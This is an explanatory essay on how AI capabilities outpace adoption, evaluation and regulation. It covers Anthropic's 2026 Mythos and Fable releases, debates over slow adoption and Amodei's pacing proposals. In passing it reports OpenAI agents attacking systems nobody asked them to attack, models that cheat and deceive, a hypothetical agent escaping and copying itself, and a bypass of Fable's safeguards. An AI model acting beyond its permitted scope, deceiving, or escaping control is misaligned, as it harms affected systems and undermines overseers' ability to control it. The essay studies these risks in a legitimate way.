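# When AI capabilities advance faster than institutions adopt and understand them: the consequences for safety

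## How AI models are built, released, replaced and adopted

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest reached by a given date. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models and replace them every few months. The firms that buy the models, the researchers who test them and the governments that write rules for them move more slowly. As a result, much of what outsiders know about AI concerns models that the developers have already surpassed, and experts disagree about whether this makes AI more or less dangerous. As background to that disagreement, this section describes what happens to a model between its training and its retirement, and who can observe it.

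### From training to retirement

Most frontier models are large language models. The developer first trains a model to predict text from the internet and other sources, which gives it broad knowledge, and then trains it further until it behaves like an assistant. This process produces many versions of the same model. Developers save "snapshots" during training, and some also make a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals so that testers can find out what the model can do. Few people outside the company can observe a model at this stage.

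Staff then begin to use the model in their own work. A model that staff can use but the public cannot is called an internal model. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, is an early argument for watching this stage. Developers' safety policies mostly called for tests before public release, which works when the main danger is to the customer but less well when a model can do damage from inside the company that made it.

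AI companies sometimes let outside assessors work inside them. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR kept a small team at Anthropic, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time posts. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed company data on benchmarks, computing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access of this sort is an embedded evaluator. The public learns much less than the evaluator does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

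Testing overlaps with internal use. The developer runs most tests itself and invites outside groups, including some government bodies, to run others, then publishes the results in a document called a system card. The version that testers get may differ from the one that is released. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that its red-teamers (people who try to make a model behave dangerously) had used an earlier, helpful-only version. Anthropic had not directly compared that version with the final one, but expected the two to be broadly similar in the abilities that matter for risk.

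Releasing a model takes a lot of extra work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) lists some of it in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. The company has to build user interfaces and classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests), arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, deal with lawyers and the press, and train the model for jobs its own researchers hardly need, such as designing slides. After release, anyone with an account can probe the model, but the classifiers still screen their requests.

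Adoption comes next, when organisations make the model part of their ordinary work. Each customer sees little beyond its own use, while the developer sees far more. Anthropic, for example, keeps all traffic on its strongest class of models for 30 days to detect attacks. Replacement tends to be gradual. When Fable 5 arrived, the older Opus 4.8 stayed in service to answer requests that Fable's classifiers block. Once the developer retires a model by ceasing to serve it, outsiders cannot rerun a test or reproduce an accident on it unless the developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

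### The Mythos and Fable models of 2026

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show most of this sequence with unusually exact dates. The company released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and its staff got a better model, Claude Mythos Preview, 19 days later, on 24 February. Early signs in training had suggested that the new model would be very capable, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it describes a 24-hour review of its behaviour before widespread internal use, the first the company had arranged, to make sure it would not damage internal systems. The model passed, but the review did not catch everything. Anthropic also reported problems in its own safety processes that it found only after using the model internally.

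Mythos Preview proved able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. So when Anthropic announced it on 7 April, the company gave it only to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, under a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which followed on 9 June, are two configurations of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, some of which are lifted in Mythos 5 for vetted partners.

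Three days later, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government had ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from the models, including its own foreign employees, and it could not check customers' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, several weaker models already on the market could identify the same software flaws as Fable.

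| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 | The public |
| 24 February | Staff start using an early Mythos Preview | Anthropic staff |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Staff and selected partners |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5), partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | US government imposes export controls; Anthropic suspends both models | No customers |
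| 26 June | Government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations | Those organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | As on 26 June |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | The public |

Twice in this period, Anthropic indicated that a model it was selling had been surpassed or soon would be. On 7 April it called Opus 4.6, then two months old, its "previous frontier model", although the public could not use the new one. On the day Fable 5 went on sale, the company told customers that it had "more capable models arriving in the coming months". It soon launched Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, describes as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. By 22 September, fifteen weeks after Fable 5's launch, METR had published an evaluation of another model, Opus 5.5. METR lists that evaluation in *How we recommend assessing risks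 of loss of control*.

### Four kinds of lag

The internal-to-public lag is the time, or the difference in capability, between the best model in use inside a developer and the best one it has released. On this timeline it opened on 24 February, when staff had Mythos Preview and the public had Opus 4.6. For most purposes it closed 105 days later, on 9 June, since Anthropic then described the model behind Fable 5 as the most capable it had ever trained. In cybersecurity and much of biology, however, Fable 5 routes questions to Opus 4.8, so ordinary users got no closer to the frontier in those fields. The suspension then reopened the gap between partners' earlier access and everyone else's for most of June. As Patel points out, when progress speeds up, the same number of days represents a larger difference in capability.

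The adoption lag runs from the day a capability becomes publicly available to the day an organisation uses it in its ordinary work, so it ends at a different time for each organisation. For Fable 5 it began on 9 June, or on 1 July if the three days before the suspension are not counted. The payments company Stripe, which had early access, reported that it changed a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. But a trial like this is some way from ordinary work, and price also affects adoption. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, noted that Anthropic made the model a standing part of its Max and Team Premium subscriptions only from 20 July; people on cheaper plans still paid for it separately. The capability overhang is what available models can do beyond what people use them for.

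The evaluation lag is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. It can be zero, as when a system card published on launch day includes results from METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Researchers without early access cannot start testing until release, and may have difficulty even then. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts and passed others to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%, so the score measured the older model's performance.

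Outside scrutiny of internal models also arrives late, although these models have no release date from which to measure the delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, assesses Anthropic's judgement of the models it had on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If outsiders can confirm an early warning only after sixteen weeks, there is less time to respond to it.

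The regulatory lag is the time between a capability appearing and a rule that addresses it taking effect. For Mythos Preview's hacking ability, the start is easier to date than the end, which depends on what counts as a rule. The ability existed by 24 February at the latest, although only staff could have noticed it then, and it became public on 7 April. A US executive order on advanced AI followed on 2 June. The export controls of 12 June took effect within hours, but they were an emergency order covering two products and lasted 18 days. If "rule" means a standing legal duty to have outsiders test such models before release, the lag had not ended that summer, because Anthropic was still only proposing such a law.

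### Measuring how far apart two models are

Dates show how long a gap lasted but not how wide it was. For width, many analysts use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one score. The method, as the reference page *Epoch AI* explains, is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model gets a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is then

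1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

so that a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores one half. A computer picks the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Models that have never taken the same test can still share a scale, as long as other models link the tests. Epoch AI anchors the scale by giving OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. Only differences between scores mean anything; a model at 165 is not "10% more capable" than GPT-5.

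Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, and its numbers are not directly comparable with the public ones. Estimates of speed from such an index can change a lot depending on which model is taken as the start of a speedup. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's figures for the speedup in early 2026. The later pace is 28.8 points a year if the speedup is dated from Opus 4.5, but 67.4 if it is dated from Opus 4.6, because the estimate then depends so heavily on Mythos Preview.

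METR's time horizon uses a more tangible unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human working time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. A model with a horizon of ten hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, though the model itself may need far less time. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on public models, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure as they grow.

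Neither number measures whether a model behaves well, whether its safeguards hold, whether anybody uses it, or how much computing power is behind it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users have. If that is even roughly right, a developer can do far more with a model than a customer who has the same one.

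### The Collingridge dilemma and three responses

The lags matter for safety partly because of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, when it is still easy to change, and by the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is hard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the dilemma to explain the company's own record in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take, and feared that a detailed law would miss them. It therefore settled on transparency, and in 2025 backed state laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures. By mid-2026 Amodei thought the risks definite enough for binding rules, and worried that governments' first steps were "at least a year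 out of step" with the technology. Rapid replacement complicates the dilemma because evidence accumulates about particular models that soon disappear, while people's growing dependence on AI in general persists.

People who accept most of these facts still draw three different conclusions. One is that slow adoption protects society. Another is that development should slow until safeguards and institutions catch up. Amodei has since argued for a version of this called pacing, which means limiting the speed of development without stopping it. Patel's essay and *Beware delaying public deployment* lean towards a third, that developers should release their strongest models and people should use them more widely. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the danger lies mainly in what models can do or in what people allow them to do, and on whether a powerful model is riskier in public hands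 or in its developer's data centre. It also depends on how much people can learn about the next model from testing the last one and from accidents with it, and on whether institutions adapt better with more time or with more exposure.

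## The view that slow adoption protects society

The best-known argument that slow adoption makes AI safer comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will transform society over decades, only as fast as people and organisations change. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. On this view the adoption lag is a safety margin, because even a far more capable new model can do little damage until somebody trusts it with something important, and that takes time.

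### Invention, product development and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into stages that run at different speeds. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation, or product development, turns those methods into products that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the social process through which adoption grows. Diffusion may require companies to reorganise and legislators to change the law, so it usually takes longest.

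In legal work, the stages can be far apart. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which American lawyers take to qualify. The exam mostly tests recalling and applying knowledge, which language models do well. Preparing a court filing takes judgement about strategy, and since good lawyers disagree about strategy, nobody can mark a filing the way they mark an exam. To find out whether a model helps with filings, someone has to build a product and test it with lawyers in realistic conditions. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, but better exam scores still can't replace that testing.

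Developers can improve products only so fast, because mistakes in the real world can do harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and its losses had no consequences. Engineers improved self-driving cars through a similar loop of collecting data on the road, updating the software and moving on to harder conditions. This took more than two decades because they could not expand each trial very far without endangering people. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, and privacy rules may stop them from sharing what they have recorded. Developers may therefore have to repeat the loop in every sector, and sometimes in every firm. Factory owners similarly took decades to redesign their buildings and working practices around electricity.

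Narayanan and Kapoor see risks, like benefits, as arising "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". If they are right, the danger to the public depends on how fast people put models to consequential use, and only indirectly on how fast companies invent better ones. They expect this adoption to remain slow.

### Why safety-critical fields adopt slowly

Part of the evidence comes from earlier work in which Narayanan, Kapoor and others listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour. Examples include predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of maltreatment. Most of these systems relied on decades-old statistical methods, chiefly regression on a few hand-picked variables. More complex ones were rare, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

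"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety is a major reason for slow adoption. The more complex a model is, the harder it is for testers to foresee how it will behave once people depend on it. The paper's main example is a tool from Epic, a company that makes software for hospital records, that was supposed to warn doctors when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. Its predictions in the tests could therefore rely partly on diagnoses doctors had already made. Such predictions don't help in a hospital, where the tool is meant to warn doctors before they start treatment.

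After a failure like this, hospitals have good reason to be careful with the next tool. Regulation slows them further. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk uses.

Slow adoption gives people several chances to correct errors. An organisation can try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and breaks traffic laws or steals to do it. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more power. Regulators can also respond to accidents. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Careless companies may also lose out to careful ones.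 Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

A simple calculation shows how slow adoption helps. Suppose a flawed tool spreads to g more hospitals every year and causes r errors a year in each, until somebody finds the flaw after T years and all of them stop using it. The total number of errors is

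r × g × T² / 2.

Halving the speed of adoption halves the harm, but halving the time it takes to find the flaw cuts the harm to a quarter. So even where the argument works, noticing errors quickly matters more than adopting slowly. The calculation also assumes that each user's errors hurt only the people that user serves, which is reasonable for a hospital tool but not for everything AI can do.

### What the authors said in 2026

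Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace. But they call advanced AI transformative, and they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available.

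Kapoor and colleagues also no longer sound content with slow adoption. They criticise people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, but also people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, and a sceptic can correctly reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the next question should be how to make trials faster without making them less safe. They grant that slowing change can gain time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal, as they think it has for opponents of self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. This complicates the safety argument, because reformers who remove the bottlenecks also remove some of the delay that was protecting people, and other protections have to replace it.

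The larger concession is about AI that automates AI research, often called recursive self-improvement. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought this might be possible, but expected automation to increase gradually rather than in a sudden break. In any case, they thought the speed of progress in methods had little direct bearing on AI's impact. The 2026 essay treats recursive self-improvement as a serious prospect and puts measuring it first on the new organisation's research agenda, partly to get early warning of its effects.

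Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI self-improvement is close. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. This result is relevant because much of the excitement about self-improvement rests on checkable tasks. But the paper reporting it dates from July 2026, and developers had released stronger models by the time the essay appeared in November. The test will therefore need to be repeated, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do regularly.

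### Errors in widely used systems

How much slow adoption protects people depends on what causes the harm. A flawed product can't hurt many people until many rely on it, but an attacker needs only one working copy of a model. A developer can have an accident before it has any customers. Organisations that have held back for years may also all adopt at once.

The argument is most convincing for flawed products. If fewer hospitals use a bad sepsis tool, fewer cases are missed, and the hospitals that waited can learn from those that did not. But the history of Epic's tool is less reassuring than the lesson Narayanan and Kapoor take from it, because many organisations in a safety-critical field adopted a complex model before outsiders had properly tested it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had implemented the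 tool since 2017. The FDA did not have to review it first, and no formal system monitored its performance across sites.

Outside researchers published their study of the tool in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, and by October 2022 the health news site STAT was reporting that Epic had overhauled it. But the study came four years after the first hospitals started using the tool. If Epic had updated the tool as often as frontier developers replace their models, the study would have covered a version that hospitals had stopped using years before. Slow adoption would still have limited the number of patients affected, but finding each new flaw might have taken just as long.

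Some flaws take even longer to identify. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite social media, whose recommendation algorithms are a form of AI. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually tell what failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once, but researchers may argue for years about whether a feed harmed its users. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that market forces arguably did not work in this case and that regulators were slow to act. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so the extra time from slow adoption will be more useful in some fields than in others.

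### Misuse by a few capable attackers

The journalist Derek Thompson argued in a 2026 essay that AI looks like a normal technology in its economic effects but not in its risks. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that May in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, pointing out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse rests on the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, rather than on slow adoption. This is a big qualification, because the economic argument alone gives readers no reason to feel safe from misuse.

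The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has shown how fast AI's ability to break into computer networks can grow. It builds simulated company networks and lets models attack them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

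On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

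The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. So the result does not show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company's network.

These conditions do not all weaken the result equally. Safeguards protect nobody once attackers have a comparable model whose weights they can run and alter, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the best openly available models only months behind the best closed ones. The missing security team is also fairly realistic, since they describe schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended now. The head start is harder to discount, because nobody knows how often the models would have succeeded without it. Still, the announcement about the hardened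 network came eight months after the weakly defended one fell, and few hospitals can rebuild their defences that quickly.

An episode in October 2026 illustrates the other side of this trade-off. PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation,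 as SC Media UK noted in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

The episode went better than many had feared, and it supports the authors' claim that AI helps defenders, who found the flaws in time to write a fix. It is weaker evidence that the danger was small. Five days is a short time to judge, some intrusions go unnoticed for much longer, and emergency restrictions by large sites may have helped. The episode also shows that slow adoption does harm when it delays a security fix. The maintainers could write one fix for everybody, but the owners of a very large number of websites then had to install it, and attackers benefit from every organisation that is slow to do so.

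### Accidents inside developers

AI companies adopt their own models with almost no lag. Anthropic's staff, for instance, were using Mythos Preview months before the public got anything comparable. Most of the factors that Narayanan and Kapoor say slow adoption are weak inside these companies. Their staff already know the technology, they need no outside supplier, and they have a strong commercial reason to use their best models in their own research.

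A defender of the normal-technology view could reply that internal use is a form of deployment, so the danger still comes from deployment. That is a fair use of the word, but it gives up the claim that deployment is slow, which the argument relied on to protect people. The developer's own staff are also poorly placed to provide the gradual trial that the paperclip robot gets, because they are among the first to use each model and nobody has discovered its mistakes before them. Anthropic's short review of Mythos Preview before wide internal use, for example, did not catch everything.

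Many accidents of this sort would damage only the company. The public is at risk when a model can reach outside systems, or when a fault carries over into later models that people do use. Narayanan and Kapoor do consider an AI agent that "escapes" and copies itself after a failure by a little-known organisation. They treat it as a case of misalignment, in which a system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could settle the matter. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a detailed rebuttal, objects to creating such a category and then giving it low priority. The objection has some force here, because much of the evidence such research would need lies inside companies that disclose little of it, and slow adoption elsewhere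 does not make them disclose more.

The 2025 essay does warn that some approaches will make society less resilient, including one that fits this case, which is building "AI organizations". These are large groups of AI agents that a developer controls and runs alongside ordinary firms instead of placing agents within them. A developer that did this would not have to wait for anyone else to adopt its technology.

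### Sudden adoption after a long delay

Adoption can be slow on average and still happen in bursts. While organisations wait, the available models keep improving, and the capability overhang grows. Then a price falls, a regulator grants approval or a competitor gains an advantage, and many organisations adopt within a short time. They start with a much more capable system than they would have had earlier, and they have no experience with the weaker ones. In the calculation above, g is small for years and then suddenly large, and nobody has used those years to find the flaws.

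Narayanan and Kapoor make a very similar argument against nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. In slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan warns that such policies make shocks "much more sudden when they do occur". He and Kapoor compare the failure of such restrictions to a dam breaking. Reluctance to adopt AI inside organisations could likewise delay a shock and make it more sudden.

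Proponents of this view could answer that organisations experiment while they delay, and that each adopts at a different time because it faces different obstacles. Factories adopted electricity in roughly that way. This argument is less convincing for software that thousands of organisations buy from the same few suppliers, because a supplier can switch on a new AI feature for all its customers on the same day. People would still need time to change how they work, but they would be exposed to any security flaw in the feature immediately. Proponents acknowledge this danger, citing the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s and warning that when many products rely on one model, attackers can exploit a weakness in it across all of them.

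In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation stood in the way, and they called the adoption rate a key number to watch. The AI Futures Project had already disputed that advanced AI would be slow to diffuse. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) concluded that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If they are right, adoption is not cautious enough in one of the main fields where the normal-technology view predicts caution. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their account of slow adoption doesn't cover some of the most dangerous uses.

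### Resilience as the authors' answer

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience against the harms that slow adoption does not prevent. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. People build it before anything goes wrong, without having to predict exactly what will. Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor added that it matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

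In cybersecurity, resilience means using AI to find weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids as well as in technology companies, and paying experts who report flaws. Resilience against biological attacks means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker with good instructions still needs supplies, equipment and practical skill. The authors also want early warning systems, mandatory reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers. All of these measures would be useful even if the authors are wrong about AI.

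The historical case for this approach is fairly good. When worms began to spread across the internet, software makers improved browsers, operating systems and the way they issued fixes, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools have for years been far better than unaided humans at finding software flaws, and they became mainly defensive even though anyone could download them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was rough, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. They expect the transition with AI to be rough as well.

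After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre also said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to help society withstand the effects of AI (Woollaston, 2026, *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*).

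Resilience, the proposed remedy for misuse, also has to spread. If organisations take years or decades to absorb a new technology, they will probably take a long time to absorb new defences for the same reasons: habits, budgets, procurement rules and a shortage of people who understand the problem. Attackers face few of these delays. Slow adoption may therefore be reassuring about flawed products, but it is a reason to worry about relying on resilience against misuse. The problem is smaller where a few people can protect everyone else. A browser maker can update most of its users automatically, for example, and a limited number of companies synthesise DNA. The problem is greatest where every school or town council has to act for itself.

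Governments have done little to close that gap, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their May 2026 essay. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and they say the US federal government does these things badly because it has accumulated so many veto points and procedures. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on widely supported measures such as transparency and auditing.

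Resilience answers some of the other objections better than others. It would help most against sudden adoption, if people build it during the delay. It would not make an accident inside a developer less likely, but it could limit the damage once a model reached outside systems, and reporting rules and whistleblower protection would help outsiders hear about the accident. Some resilience measures could work against each other. The authors favour open models and wide access so that defenders have good tools, and accept that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever arrived. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course, which assumes that somebody outside the companies would notice in time that a change was needed.

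They object to relying on restrictions because these delay the spread of similar capabilities by a few months at most. But a few months can matter a good deal to a defender with known flaws to fix, and they do not dismiss this. They say that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare, if governments and companies do it well.

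## The view that development should slow until safeguards and institutions catch up

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the time organisations take to adopt a new model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to take more time too. Over three essays in 2026, he moved from asking governments to test models before release to asking them to limit how fast companies may improve their models. Some critics think such a limit would let rival states take the lead in AI or would be unenforceable, and others think it is much too weak.

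### From testing models to slowing them down

In his June essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which an agency must certify before anyone may fly in them. He proposed that independent testers examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The proposals mostly concerned release and would leave companies free to build the next model as fast as they liked.

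Compulsory testing would shorten the evaluation lag, since no model could go on sale before an outsider had tested it. But it could lengthen the internal-to-public lag, because staff might keep using a model while the public waited for the results. The regulatory lag would also remain until Congress passed the testing requirement. Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could meanwhile go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses.

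In July, employees of the AI companies asked for a way to slow down. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore want the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, including technical methods and rules.

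As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. The signatories' personal comments show how much they differ beyond that shared request. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped companies would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said people must coordinate to slow it. The preparations would not shorten any of the four lags immediately, but they could shorten the regulatory lag later, because officials would not have to work out how to measure and verify a slowdown during an emergency.

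Amodei called for an actual slowdown on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

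1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators lasting access, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

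Embedded evaluators would shorten the evaluation lag for internal models, which outsiders otherwise assess months later or never. With limits on progress, a law that takes two years to pass would still take two years, but the models it has to deal with would change less in that time.

### Why Amodei thinks time is more useful now

In 2023, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute proposed a pause. Amodei says a pause made little sense then because studying the models of the time would have taught researchers little about controlling later systems. Those models could not act coherently in the world and were incapable of serious deception or cyberattacks. Current models do cheat and deceive in ways that researchers can study. Amodei thinks that if a slowdown gave researchers even an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability, they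 could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Companies would also have longer to build safeguards, outside evaluators to check them, and the public to debate how people should use AI.

This argument is stronger for alignment research than for institutions. Courts, hospitals and legislatures could have used three more years even if researchers could have learned nothing about deception from the models of 2023. Amodei would presumably answer, as he did in June, that lawmakers could not design good rules while the form of the danger was unclear. That answer applies to detailed safety rules, but much of what institutions lacked in 2023, such as expert staff and secure computer systems, did not depend on knowing what form the danger would take.

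In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity argues that at each stage of AI development, people need enough time to make sure the systems they build in the next stage will be safe. AI that automates alignment research would help, because people could do more safety work in the same time. So a slowdown is most useful when it slows capabilities work but lets safety work continue, perhaps with the help of the newest models. Amodei's next proposal makes roughly this distinction.

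### The November principles and the waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. Companies would have to submit a risk assessment whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either activity. In June, Amodei had concentrated on the models that companies sell.

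The speed limit is the most specific of the five. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He would still let companies use AI to write code and make chips run more efficiently, as he notes they have for years. He suggests separating the two with a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days that a company has a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, it could not use that model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially.

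Anthropic is trying a shorter version itself. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable. As worded, neither version stops the company from testing the new model, using it for safety research or ordinary office work, or selling it. Older models and human researchers may also keep building the successor. Anthropic's wording leaves some doubt about whether staff may use an unfinished snapshot for capabilities research before the 14 days begin.

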